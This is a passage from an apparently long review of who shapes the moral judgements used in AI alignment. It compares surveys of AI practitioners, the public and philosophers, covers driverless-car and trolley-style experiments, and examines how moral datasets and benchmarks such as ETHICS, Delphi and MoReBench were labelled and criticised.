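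Among the public, 76% put safety in their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Crowd workers gave similar answers, although fewer of them chose accountability. The practitioners' choices were more spread out. They picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. The practitioners did not favour performance more than the other groups did, although earlier work had identified it as the central value in machine-learning research.

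The practitioners also rated most of the values as less important than the public did. This is compatible with their greater interest in fairness, because people have to prioritise when they pick five values but not when they rate each one separately. The survey doesn't show why the practitioners' ratings were lower. They may care less, or they may know the trade-offs each safeguard involves and hesitate to call all of them extremely important.

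The gaps were fairly small. Among people with similar characteristics, the practitioners' largest shortfall was on accountability, which they rated 0.10 lower against a baseline of 0.82. Asking the same question about a film-streaming service instead of a bank lowered the rating by 0.18, so the setting mattered more than the profession. All three groups put safety above autonomy and transparency, and most people put privacy above performance. The groups disagreed most about whether to put fairness above performance, with the public split almost evenly and practitioners leaning towards fairness.

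Part of that lean comes from politics. In this survey, 52% of the practitioners and 26% of the public called themselves liberal, and liberals in general were more likely to favour fairness. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference accounts for about 27% of the gap between the two groups' views of fairness. Once they allowed for politics and other characteristics, the practitioners' remaining lean towards fairness over performance was too small to distinguish from chance. Women and black respondents rated most values as more important than other people did, and the practitioner group contained fewer of both. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness above performance, which surprised the researchers.

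Answers varied much more within the groups than between them. The setting, the group and every personal characteristic in the analysis together accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in importance ratings, and 3% to 8% in the choices between values. Whether someone builds AI systems is therefore a weak guide to how they will answer. A developer who replaced five practitioners on a panel with five members of the public might change the panel's priorities, but replacing them with five other practitioners could easily have a similar effect.

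These practitioners may also not represent their profession well. People who answer a call on Twitter for a survey about AI ethics may be more interested in fairness than their colleagues are. Even a random sample of 140 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for a result near 50%.

The questions cover moral priorities rather than verdicts on individual cases, and people with the same priorities may still disagree about cases. Participants may also have meant different things by "fairness", which the researchers didn't investigate. The similarity between crowd workers and the public is useful for a developer who wants a cheap guide to broad priorities, but it may not extend to individual cases.

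### AI researchers and experts beside the public

The University College London survey is much larger. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 81% were men. The team compared the answers with surveys of the UK public from 2023.

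Pew Research Center ran a similar comparison in the United States. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* draws on a representative survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024 and a separate survey answered by 1,013 AI experts. The table's US figures for experts and the public come from *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), a news report on Pew's findings. The table's other figures come from O'Donovan's team.

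| Answer | AI researchers or experts | Public | What the question concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% (UK) | Risks and benefits |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% (UK) | Benefits |
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% (US) | A forecast |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 15% | 51% (US) | A general attitude |
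| Companies may train models only on work whose creators have given explicit permission | 47% in universities, 43% in industry | 37% (UK) | Policy, and the morality of consent |

The largest gaps, in the first four rows, aren't evidence of moral disagreement, because someone who expects AI to improve medicine and someone who expects it to help fraudsters may care equally about the sick and about victims of fraud. The groups agreed more about what could go wrong. UK adults and AI researchers chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Pew Research Center (2025) likewise found that experts and the public both wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short, though people with different moral views can agree about policy.

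Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still see its dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists, but only 21% of the public, saw both high risks and high benefits. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked their own respondents for their greatest worry about AI, no single answer dominated. Eight percent of women named bias, twice the share of men, and only 3% of respondents named existential risk. These answers date from 2024, so they may not describe what researchers think now.

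A few of the London questions are closer to moral questions. Two-thirds of the researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be accountable for the systems' real-world effects. When explaining an AI system's decisions conflicted with accuracy, researchers cared less about explanation than the British public did. The question about training data is also partly moral, because it concerns whether a company may use people's work without their consent.

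The table makes researchers look stricter than the public on that question because 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Excluding those answers, 49% of the public and about 49% of university researchers wanted explicit permission, along with about 45% of researchers in industry. The same adjustment removes a gap in the other direction. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25% of industry researchers, but only 20% of the UK public, would let companies train on any publicly available data. Without the "don't know" answers, these figures become about 26% and 27%.

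A low response rate is harder to correct. The London team received usable responses from only about 4% of the people it invited. Suppose researchers are evenly divided over whether creators should answer for their systems, but those who think they should are twice as likely to complete a survey about responsibility. They would then supply two-thirds of the responses, the same share the team found. Nobody knows whether this happened, but the large sample wouldn't prevent this bias. Pew Research Center could weight its public sample to match the US population, but it left its expert results unweighted because it had no comparable information about AI experts as a whole. Pew surveyed another 5,119 members of its public panel in February 2026, which updates only the public side of the comparison.

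Researchers' views of the public may matter more for alignment than these gaps do. According to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation report on the same survey, researchers wanted AI to reflect human values but tended to regard the public as lacking knowledge. They also wanted to involve the public "downstream, not upstream", after the main design decisions. If developers followed that preference, engineers would still choose the cases and write the instructions, and the public would comment on the finished model.

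### Where philosophers agree and where they don't

The 2020 PhilPapers survey covers philosophers' moral views in more detail than either survey covers those of AI researchers. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers, mostly at universities in English-speaking countries, up to 100 questions, and 1,785 responded. About 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. About 32% favoured deontology, which emphasises duties and rights, and 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. Respondents could favour more than one theory.

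The philosophers agreed more about some cases. In a version of Switch, 63% said one ought to divert the trolley and 13% said one ought not to. In a version of Push, 22% would push the man and 56% would not. The rest gave other answers, such as that they were undecided or that the question was unclear.

This supports the reply that philosophers can disagree about theories and still agree about what to do. A developer who wanted labels for these two cases would get a clear majority either way, although the experiments on order effects suggest that the size of the majority could change with the order of the questions. But the same survey found philosophers almost evenly divided on whether it is permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances. About 48% thought it was, while 45% favoured vegetarianism or veganism. Singer used this question to illustrate how philosophers' skills should help,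 but half a century later those skills hadn't led philosophers to agree on an answer.

The PhilPapers results are therefore a reason for developers to check agreement case by case. A developer who relies on one philosopher could commit a model to a view that most of the profession rejects, while using a panel would not by itself commit the model to one theory. The survey includes logicians and historians of philosophy as well as ethicists, so its averages don't describe moral philosophers in particular.

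### Whom a driverless car should protect

Engineers, regulators and the public have all taken positions on crashes that a driverless car can't avoid. At the Paris motor show in 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and safety at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that if a car could be sure of saving one person, it should save that person, meaning the one in the car. News reports presented this as a decision to put customers before pedestrians. Daimler, the parent company at the time, denied having made such a decision. It said that neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh human lives against each other, and that it aimed to protect everyone on the road.

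Von Hugo's reasoning rested partly on certainty. Suppose a car can stay on course, which saves its one occupant but kills two pedestrians, or swerve into a wall, which kills the occupant and gives each pedestrian a 40% chance of surviving. Swerving would save 0.8 lives on average, compared with one for staying on course, so an engineer who only wanted to save the most lives would protect the occupant. If each pedestrian's chance were 60%, swerving would save 1.2 lives on average, so the same engineer would swerve. An engineer can therefore favor occupants because of what the car can control, without believing that customers matter more. Von Hugo's remark doesn't show how much each consideration influenced him, and one manager's answer can't show what engineers in general think.

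In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The commission included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and people from the car industry. Its ninth rule forbids cars to distinguish between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition. The rule allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but it forbids people who create traffic risks to sacrifice uninvolved people. This last restriction seems to count against a general policy of saving occupants at the expense of bystanders.

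The public's answers come mainly from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose between two outcomes of a crash. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed about 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and younger people over older ones. Visitors also slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

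The public and the commission agree that a car may try to reduce the number of victims. The public's apparent disagreement with the German rule on age depends heavily on the choices people are given. Visitors to the website had to choose one outcome or the other, and could not ask the car to ignore age. When Bigman and Gray (2020) let people choose to treat everyone equally, most did. The website also told visitors who was young or old, but an engineer might object that a car's sensors can't reliably tell.

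The visitors weren't a representative sample either. They had found the website and chosen to play, and those who gave personal details were mostly young, educated men. Even with 40 million of their decisions, researchers can't tell what people who never visited would prefer.

People may also approve of choices they wouldn't make themselves. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) found that most participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but they were less willing to buy such a car for themselves. A company that studied its customers' buying intentions could therefore conclude that the public wants cars to protect their occupants, even if most of those customers thought it more moral to save the pedestrians. For value alignment, moral judgements seem the better guide, because the car's behaviour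 also affects pedestrians, who have no part in the purchase.

### Judging the engineers who programmed the robot

The manager, the commission and the website's visitors were also answering different questions. One can ask what a driver should do in a crash, what a car should do, or what engineers should program the car to do. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether changing the question in this way affects people's answers.

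In their experiment, 1,002 US adults read about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. If nobody acts, the train will hit a wall and kill all four. Someone at the scene can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether the person or robot should do it. In the last version, participants judged whether the company's engineers should program a robot to do it.

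| Whom participants judged | Said it was permissible | Said they should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71% | 73% |
| A repair robot | 71% | 79% |
| The same robot, with a statement that engineers had programmed it | 62% | 68% |
| The engineers programming the robot | 63% | 65% |

People judged the man and the robot in much the same way, but fewer approved of sacrificing the miner once the story mentioned engineers. The researchers describe the change as a move towards deontology, since more people seemed to apply a rule against killing. Participants' written explanations fit this description, as the share that relied on duties or rules rose from 17% for the robot alone to 27% for the engineers. A language model helped to classify the explanations, and the researchers treat this result as tentative.

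Talk of stricter rules can also overstate the effect, since a majority approved of diverting the train in every version. The clearest result is the 13-point drop in "should" answers from the robot alone to the engineers, which is the only result that would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The corresponding 8-point drop from the repairman to the engineers could be due to chance. It is therefore safer to conclude that people judge a robot differently when they think about its designers than to conclude that they hold engineers to a higher standard than other people.

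Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People might accept one tragic decision at the scene but object to turning it into a rule for every future accident. Or they might object to any machine deciding who lives. Some written answers support the second explanation. Of the people who judged the programmed robot, 12% said that robots lack moral agency, compared with 6% of those who judged the engineers. But both explanations could be true, and the experiment didn't distinguish between them. Participants also weren't told whether the engineers had written an explicit rule or trained the robot on data, which might matter to people who consider how deliberate the choice was.

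Annotation instructions can contain the same difference. "Which response should the chatbot give?" resembles the question about the robot, while "Which response should the company train the chatbot to give?" resembles the one about the engineers. If the second wording lowered support for response A by 13 points in the diagnosis case, support would fall from 55% to 42%, and A would lose its majority. Nobody has shown that the effect found in the mine train case also occurs in questions about family secrets, but a developer could test both wordings cheaply. Smaller changes in wording can also affect answers. About 13% of the participants answered the "permissible" and "should" questions differently, and most of these thought that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway.

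These results are hard to compare with those of the PhilPapers survey, because the numbers of victims differed and only the philosophers could decline to choose. Among philosophers who chose one of the two main answers to the trolley case, 83% would switch, while 73% of American participants thought the repairman should divert the train. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers and other academics the same cases, the two groups' answers differed very little.

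Participants in the experiment reported how much they knew about AI, how often they used it and whether they had studied it, and none of these predicted their judgements. This is a little evidence against the idea that familiarity with AI in itself changes people's moral views. It is weaker evidence about professional engineers, whose judgements may also be influenced by deadlines and employers.

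### What a technology-ethics course might change

Any difference between engineers and philosophers might come from their training. *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) studies a Princeton course that taught ethical theories and cases of harm from technology, and included role-plays of software development. The study compared 67 students who took the course in spring 2023 with 315 who had not taken it but had similar interests and degree subjects.

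Each student read four scenarios about developing a product, such as facial-recognition software, and answered on seven-point scales. Two of the scenarios spelled out the ethical concerns and two did not. The course students saw more of a moral issue in the scenarios (an average of 5.77 against 5.20). They gave more weight to society's goals (5.72 against 5.36) and less to the organisation's (4.74 against 5.13). They also said they would rely more on deliberation and be more likely to seek out people with different perspectives.

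The researchers say they can't conclude that the course caused these differences. They had planned to survey students before and after the course, but only 33 of the course students completed both surveys, so they compared the two groups at the end. Students had chosen to take the course, and those most interested in ethics may also have been the most willing to answer questions about it. The available answers from the start of term showed few differences between the groups, which is mildly reassuring, but they came from a small part of the sample. The researchers also kept 39 participants who had failed an attention check, though they had originally planned to exclude them.

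Even a real effect would be narrower than it first appears. Foster-Hanson and colleagues report no significant difference in moral awareness when the scenarios left the ethical concerns unstated, although anticipating such concerns was one of the course's main aims. The Princeton study also didn't measure students' verdicts, and two students who both see that a product threatens privacy could still disagree about whether to release it. Teaching may affect verdicts as well, since earlier research cited in the study found that an ethics course changed students' views on subjects such as abortion and eating meat.

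Students also reported only what they would do, and their survey answers had no consequences for them. Course students said they would put society ahead of their employer more often, but they also thought that working developers normally put their own careers first. The researchers ask whether these students will keep their priorities once they have bills to pay. Answering that would require following them into their jobs, or randomly offering the course to working engineers and comparing their decisions about real products.

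## Who labelled the moral datasets used in AI research

Surveys show how engineers and philosophers would answer, but a model learns only from the people whose answers are in its data. The methods behind the best-known datasets suggest that alignment researchers don't often ask philosophers to judge moral cases, despite what Peterson's survey of 240 philosophers might imply. Crowd workers have supplied most of the labels, though some researchers now use language models instead. Philosophers have supplied theories and, occasionally, scoring criteria.

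### From ethicists' verdicts to crowd workers' labels

An early system called GenEth learned from ethicists' judgements. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, described it in 2014. They gave the program dilemmas with two possible actions, using only cases in which ethicists agreed on the better action. Each action had scores for how far it satisfied or violated certain duties, such as preventing harm or respecting a person's autonomy. The program subtracted one action's scores from the other's and searched for a rule that fitted all the ethicists' judgements.

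Suppose ethicists agree that response B is better than A in a version of the diagnosis case where B scores three points higher on honesty and one point lower on privacy. They also agree that A is better in a version where B scores one point higher on honesty and three points lower on privacy. The program might then infer that the assistant should prefer the more honest response when it scores at least three points higher on honesty and no more than one point lower on privacy. People can read such a rule and object to it, which is harder to do with a model trained on thousands of labels.

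The Andersons put test questions to five ethicists, whose answers matched GenEth's principles about 88% of the time. This result is encouraging, though one of the five worked on the project. The method requires someone to score the duties in every case, so it suits small sets of cases better than the very large ones that researchers use for language models.

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) based their dataset, ETHICS, on philosophers' theories but not on philosophers' own judgements. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. They argued that computer scientists should draw on centuries of ethical thought instead of reinventing ethics. But workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, wrote most of the examples, and other workers relabelled them. About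 11,000 longer scenarios came from Reddit.

The workers didn't need to know the theories because the researchers had turned each one into an everyday task. For the part on duties, a worker might write that someone has asked a friend to walk the dog, then add good and bad excuses for not doing it. For utilitarianism, workers wrote two similar scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. A utilitarian philosopher would also consider everyone else affected. The categories come from the theories, but the labels are ordinary judgements by workers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

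Takeshita and Rzepka (2025), in *JETHICS*, followed the same method in Japanese. Crowd workers wrote and labelled 77,896 examples, and three or four other workers checked each label. Agreement (kappa) averaged 0.61. It was 0.78 for the duties of a role, such as exam invigilator, but only 0.18 for utilitarianism.

The instructions probably contributed to the low agreement figure. Hendrycks and colleagues told their workers to rank scenarios as a typical American would, whereas the Japanese workers relied on their own ideas of well-being. Takeshita and Rzepka think this explains the disagreement, since well-being is so personal. If they are right, a developer could raise agreement by asking annotators to predict what most people think, even if the annotators' own values stayed the same.

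The Japanese labels also show how much a verdict can depend on who gives it. The workers judged it unacceptable for one person to sing the theme song of *Anpanman*, a children's cartoon, at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony, but GPT-4o labelled it acceptable. A philosopher from another country might well have agreed with GPT-4o, and training in moral philosophy would not have helped them reach the workers' verdict.

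### Delphi and its critics

The same approach drew much more criticism once the public could see a model's verdicts. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million moral judgements from several earlier datasets, including part of ETHICS. Most of the people who made these judgements were American crowd workers. Visitors to the Delphi website could describe an action and get back a short verdict, such as "it's wrong".

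Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised Delphi in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). Delphi's creators presented it as descriptive, meaning that it predicted what people think, but its answers were judgements about what was right or wrong. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (2023), Vida, Simon and Lauscher consider this part of a wider problem in language research and list ETHICS among the other projects that have it. Researchers can check the claim "most of the American workers we asked would call this rude" by asking more workers, but majority agreement does not by itself justify the moral judgement "this is rude".

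Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, cite Talat and colleagues for the argument that matching crowd workers' judgements is illegitimate when the workers don't represent the people a system affects. The same objection would apply just as much to philosophers. A panel of ethics professors might give more careful answers than crowd workers, but it would represent the public even less.

Delphi's creators replied that it was a research prototype for studying how well a machine can predict moral judgements, and that nobody should use it for advice. They acknowledged that it reflected the views of American workers. They also argued that AI systems are already used in situations where moral norms matter, so a system that doesn't account for those norms would also be dangerous. They had used other people's judgements partly because they were reluctant to impose their own values.

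This reply defends the research well, but the website less well. Although the judgements came from other people, the researchers still influenced the results by choosing the datasets and deciding how to combine them. Users who are warned not to take advice from Delphi also still can't tell whose opinion a particular verdict reflects. The team could have answered much of the criticism by showing what share of workers had disagreed about similar cases and which countries the workers came from.

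### What happens when researchers discard disputed cases

Delphi would answer almost any question, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues tried to keep divisive subjects, such as mercy killing and capital punishment, out of ETHICS. They wanted clear-cut examples, such as a narrator who says "I broke into a building". They also threw out scenarios with low agreement among the workers who relabelled them.

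They had a good reason to filter the data, since they were testing whether models knew basic moral norms. A test that marks one reasonable answer to a difficult question as wrong would give a misleading score. They also presented ETHICS as a way to measure moral knowledge, and said it was too small to teach a model that knowledge. But filtering makes a dataset much less useful for studying whether groups of people judge differently.

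Suppose a pool of annotators is half engineers and half philosophers. On 80 of 100 cases, 95% of each group gives the same answer. On the other 20, 80% of the engineers approve of the action but only 20% of the philosophers do. The developer draws five annotators at random for each case and keeps it only if at least four of them agree. On average, this is what remains:

| Who is in the pool | Easy cases kept (of 80) | Disputed cases kept (of 20) | Label on the disputed cases kept |
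|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and philosophers equally | 78 | 7.5 | "Approve" half the time |
| Engineers only | 78 | 15 | "Approve" 99% of the time |
| Philosophers only | 78 | 15 | "Disapprove" 99% of the time |

With the mixed pool, the disputed share of the dataset falls from 20% to about 9%. Anyone who later asked engineers and philosophers to judge these cases would find that they agree on most of them, and might conclude that it hardly matters who does the labelling. The labels of the remaining disputed cases also depend on which five people judged them.

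When all the annotators come from one profession, most of the disputed cases stay in the dataset, but their labels look like a consensus, even though another profession would reverse them. To detect this disagreement, the developer would need annotators from both professions and would have to keep the disputed cases and record who gave each label.

Takeshita and Rzepka also excluded examples that split their annotators, and they argue that the low kappa for utilitarianism therefore doesn't compromise the dataset's overall quality. That is reasonable if quality means having labels that most annotators accept. But the remaining examples are those on which the annotators' personal ideas of well-being coincided, so a model could score well on them without having learned much about how those ideas differ.

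GenEth learns its rule only from cases on which ethicists agree, then applies it to cases they haven't judged. If ethicists would disagree about one of these, the rule may still favour one action, and the training cases can't show whether it should.

### Philosophers write the marking scheme

MoReBench, released in 2025, gave philosophers a larger role. Lazar explains in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that researchers at New York University and the data company Scale AI gathered 1,000 cases from existing datasets and recruited philosophers to write detailed criteria for analysing each one. A model writes an analysis of each case and earns points for the criteria it meets, with more points for more important criteria. The best models scored around 60–70%.

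Asking philosophers for criteria uses their skill in argument and avoids reducing a difficult case to one correct verdict. But the philosophers still decided how much each consideration counted, and other people had already chosen and described the cases, which came from earlier datasets.

Lazar, himself a philosopher, objects that nobody knows how good a score of 65% is. Only the models wrote analyses, since the philosophers' job was to write the criteria, so there is no human score to compare with. A philosopher analysing a case without seeing the criteria might also miss a third of the points, especially if a colleague had written the criteria.

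Lazar and a colleague gave models the same task as the philosophers. When they scored the models' criteria against the philosophers' using MoReBench's own method, the highest score was 89%. The models' criteria were also less ambiguous, and removing ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria significantly raised the models' original scores. Lazar suggests that the models did better than the philosophers at this task.

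The evidence supports that conclusion for clarity, which the instructions specified, but it doesn't show that the models have better moral judgement. A clear criterion can still give too much weight to politeness, and a comparison that uses the philosophers' criteria as the standard can't show that the models' criteria are morally better. Still, if models can write usable criteria this cheaply, developers will have less reason to pay philosophers to write them.

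The amount of work involved is already a problem for philosophers who want to label data themselves. Lazar's lab annotated 190 video clips for a test of moral reasoning about everyday scenes, noting the morally relevant features, the reasons those features provided and a sensible course of action. This took many people from across the lab, and Lazar says good labels for such material are incredibly hard to get. Crowd workers produced more than a hundred thousand examples for ETHICS, but put far less thought into each one.

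### The same label for different reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) returned to ETHICS in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* to study the reasons behind moral judgements, which labels don't record. They selected 500 items, 100 from each of its five parts, because they thought many of the original items could be answered without much moral thought. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item. For three of the parts, the annotators also chose their reasons from a fixed list, which for some questions included principles such as preventing harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. Seven language models did the same.

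The annotators agreed on 88% of final labels, with a kappa of 0.755. The three strongest models matched the annotators' majority label on 88% to 89% of items. Agreement on the reasons was much lower.

In one item, a driver asked to pay at a toll booth answers, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse. Two annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all items of this kind, the annotators most often marked the excuse as irrelevant (38% of the time), while the three strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

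To compare choices of principles, the researchers divided the number of principles two judges had both chosen by the number that either had chosen. If one judge picks harm and another picks harm and disrespect, the overlap is 1/2. These are the average overlaps for the two parts of the dataset that used the list of principles:

| Who is compared | Commonsense morality | Duties and excuses |
|---|---|---|
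| Annotators with each other | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| The three strongest models with each other | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Annotators with models | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The annotators' overlap with each other was only slightly higher than their overlap with the models, although Machidon and colleagues emphasise the gap between people and models. Annotators who gave the same labels often had different reasons. Some of this disagreement is due to the measure, since choosing among ten principles leaves more room to differ than choosing between two verdicts. The models' consistent patterns, such as their tendency to choose "morally wrong", are stronger evidence that they differ from people.

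Even that pattern may partly reflect how the models used the categories. Several also marked it as morally wrong to say that the dog doesn't need a walk today because it had one yesterday, so they may have used "morally wrong" for any bad excuse. The researchers also warn that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer, and the same is true of people.

People who reach the same verdict for different reasons may disagree when the case changes. Suppose an engineer and a philosopher both choose response B in the diagnosis case. The engineer worries that hiding the illness will delay treatment, and the philosopher objects to the lie in the cover story. If the patient is already being treated and still wants the cover story, the engineer may switch to A. If the patient needs treatment but asks only how to redirect the letters, the philosopher may switch instead. A dataset with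 only the first case would show them agreeing.

The study doesn't show whether engineers and philosophers differ in this way. Machidon and colleagues report that the five annotators shared a broadly Central European background but don't say whether any had trained in philosophy. The same method would work well for comparing professions and could reveal differences that a survey of verdicts would miss.

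### Convenient annotators and machine labels

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that shows the decisions behind a model's answer and lets the user change them. For the part on AI alignment, the researchers recruited five computer science graduate students at their own university, chosen as likely to have views on alignment already. Each student took one controversial or risky request from a set that OpenAI had used to gather public opinion, ranked four answers to it, and described the ideal answer. The students then spent about 35 minutes judging alternatives in the interface and revised their descriptions.

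Two of the five students changed their ideal answer. One had first wanted a reply about skin-whitening products to begin with the harm they do, but later preferred one that gave historical and commercial background and asked what the user wanted to know. This suggests that a quick ranking can record a view the annotator would revise after more thought. However, the students may have changed their answers partly because the researchers had asked them to do the task twice.

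The same study included five students who had taken at least one philosophy course, but they wrote essays on questions such as whether we should fear death. The researchers seem to have found it natural to treat alignment annotation as work for computer scientists. They were testing an interface and didn't train a model on the answers, so the choice did no harm. It would matter if a developer used such a small group to set a model's values, because replacing one student would replace a fifth of the judgements.

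Other researchers have a language model produce the labels. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdict that value supported. In one example, someone refuses to lend money to a struggling friend. The model labelled the value as security and the verdict as approval of the refusal.

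Two people checked 290 of the posts and rated how reasonable the labels were on a five-point scale. The average rating was 4.10 for the choice of value and 4.38 for the verdict. Their agreement was good, with weighted kappas of about 0.7. But these ratings don't show that the checkers would have chosen the same labels themselves. A checker who thought the loan was about loyalty could still rate security as a reasonable answer, and the dataset would then keep the model's label.

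*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) relies almost entirely on models to write and score its cases. One model extracted 114,745 pairs of opposing prompts from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. In one pair, the tested model is asked to explain why sweatshops harm workers, then why they are necessary and beneficial. Another model scores whether the two answers express the same underlying view. People judged only 200 sample pairs, to check the scoring. This allows a far larger test than any panel of philosophers could produce, but the moral choices then depend on the prompts and on the models that wrote and scored the cases.

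### What the literature reviews counted

Vida and colleagues examined 92 papers on morality in language research and found that 61 of them (66%) didn't define the moral terms they used. Concepts from moral psychology appeared in 59 papers, but those from moral philosophy appeared in only 26.

Snoswell and colleagues, a group of moral philosophers and philosophically trained computer scientists, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. Their review appeared in 2026 at AAAI, a major AI conference. They found that 52 of the papers (75%) compared a model's judgements with a reference standard, including crowd workers' labels and experts' judgements, such as those in a study of eight medical ethics cases. Many of the papers measured how well models matched crowd workers.

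All but one of the 69 papers tested verdicts, and 33 also asked for justifications. Snoswell and colleagues are more concerned that almost all the cases come with the morally relevant facts already picked out. Whoever picks out those facts has done most of the moral reasoning before an annotator or a model sees the case, so the shortage of philosophers among case writers matters at least as much as the shortage among labellers.

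Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment. Most of the papers didn't define values and used people's preferences as a substitute. The reviewers also found that alignment researchers seldom consult other disciplines that study values, and are replacing human annotators with synthetic data and model judges. The reviewers worry that this will leave people fewer ways to contest the values in a model.

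None of these percentages measures how often philosophers supply labels. A paper can leave "values" undefined and still use philosophers' judgements. The reviews also cover different kinds of research, and Ahmed and colleagues concentrated on influential papers. But researchers rarely consulted other disciplines, and moral philosophy appeared in little more than a quarter of the papers on morality. Both findings would be surprising if researchers routinely recruited philosophers.

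### Do moral benchmarks need right answers?

Better annotators wouldn't help if the whole idea of scoring a model's ethics were mistaken. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that it is in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025). Their argument runs as follows:

1. A benchmark compares a model's answers with correct ones.
2. A benchmark for ethics therefore assumes that there are moral facts, independent of anyone's opinion, and that we can know them.
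3. Philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist. Some think that moral claims express attitudes, and others think that all such claims are false.
4. Researchers are therefore not entitled to take moral facts for granted when they claim to measure how ethical a model is.

They add that even if moral facts did exist, survey answers would be a poor substitute for them. The Moral Machine's data, for example, show what its visitors preferred, which doesn't establish how a car ought to act. A company could train a car to match those preferences and advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's, and so might win unearned trust.

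A benchmark can measure agreement with people's moral judgements without assuming that those judgements are true. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, say that their models predict widespread moral judgements. Whether most American crowd workers would condemn an action is a factual question, even if there are no moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that there may be facts about social conventions, but think researchers who build ethics benchmarks are usually aiming at moral truth.

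The reply succeeds for a researcher who claims only that a model agrees with a certain group of workers on cases they found easy. A score of 90% may show this, but it doesn't show that the model is 90% ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because this forces researchers to say whose values they mean. A dataset's name matters too, since "shared human values" suggests a much larger group than English-speaking workers in three countries.

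Snoswell and colleagues also reject a single correct answer for most moral problems, but their reason is that reasonable people disagree and combining their judgements can produce contradictions. Suppose three annotators are asked whether the patient in the diagnosis case is entitled to keep the illness private, and whether a cover story is an acceptable way to do it. Each thinks the model should write the cover story only if both answers are yes. The first annotator says yes to both, the second only to privacy, and the third only to the cover story. Two of the three then accept each condition, but two also say the model shouldn't write the story. A dataset that recorded all three majority labels would be inconsistent, even though each annotator's answers were consistent.

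They would instead test whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, and it should give adequate reasons for them, treat similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes. Consistency is the easiest of these to test without a correct answer, and VAL-Bench tries to measure it. But Gupta and colleagues admit that a model could score well on their test while holding values that many people find undesirable. A model also gets the maximum score for a pair of prompts if it refuses both.

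The other requirements still depend on who the judges are. Someone has to decide whether helping with the cover story is within the acceptable range, and philosophers might disagree with crowd workers or the public. This approach would still be better for difficult cases, because a model would no longer lose marks for disagreeing with a narrow majority.

### How common philosopher labelling is

The projects differ in what they asked people to do, so the agreement figures in this table aren't directly comparable.

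| Project | Year | Cases | Who wrote them | Who labelled them | Agreement | Disputed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth | 2014 | A small set for each kind of dilemma | The researchers, with ethicists | Ethicists | 88% match with five ethicists in a later test | Left out of training |
| ETHICS (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 2020 | Over 130,000 | Crowd workers; some from Reddit | Mostly crowd workers | High by design | Thrown out |
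| Delphi | 2021 | About 1.7 million judgements | Mostly crowd workers and internet users | Mostly crowd workers | Varied by source | Varied by source |
| JETHICS (Takeshita and Rzepka) | 2025 | 77,896 | Crowd workers | Crowd workers | Kappa 0.61 | Majority vote; split cases excluded |
| MoReBench | 2025 | 1,000 | Taken from earlier datasets | Philosophers wrote scoring criteria | No human baseline | No single verdict required |
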